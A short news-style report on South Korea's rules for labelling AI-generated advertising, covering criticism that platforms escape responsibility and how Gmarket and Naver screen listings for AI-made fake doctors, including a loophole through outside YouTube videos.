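In December 2025, the South Korean government planned to make platforms responsible for ensuring that advertisers label AI-made content, according to PBS's *South Korea to require advertisers to label AI-generated ads*. ZDNet Korea's *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백…”별도 법률로 규율해야* (홍, 2026) reports that, nearly a year later, a lawyer at a public seminar criticised the country's main AI law for still placing the labelling duty on AI businesses and leaving out the social media and streaming services where the content spreads.

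Korean shopping sites have prepared for the ban on AI-made experts, the Electronic Times reports in *'AI 가짜 의사' 광고 금지 앞두고…이커머스 셀러 관리 시험대* (윤, 2026). Gmarket scans the text inside product pictures for phrases such as "doctor recommended" and is checking both old and new listings. By late November it had found no AI-made experts endorsing food. Naver monitors listings only after they are posted, asks sellers to explain suspected violations and can suspend repeat offenders.

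Gmarket's clean result may mean only that the fake doctors appear on other sites. A seller can keep an ordinary product page on a shopping site and put the AI-made doctor in a YouTube video that sends customers to that page. To stop this, the shopping site would have to connect the outside video to one of its sellers. The Electronic Times expects the ban's effectiveness to depend on whether sites can do so.
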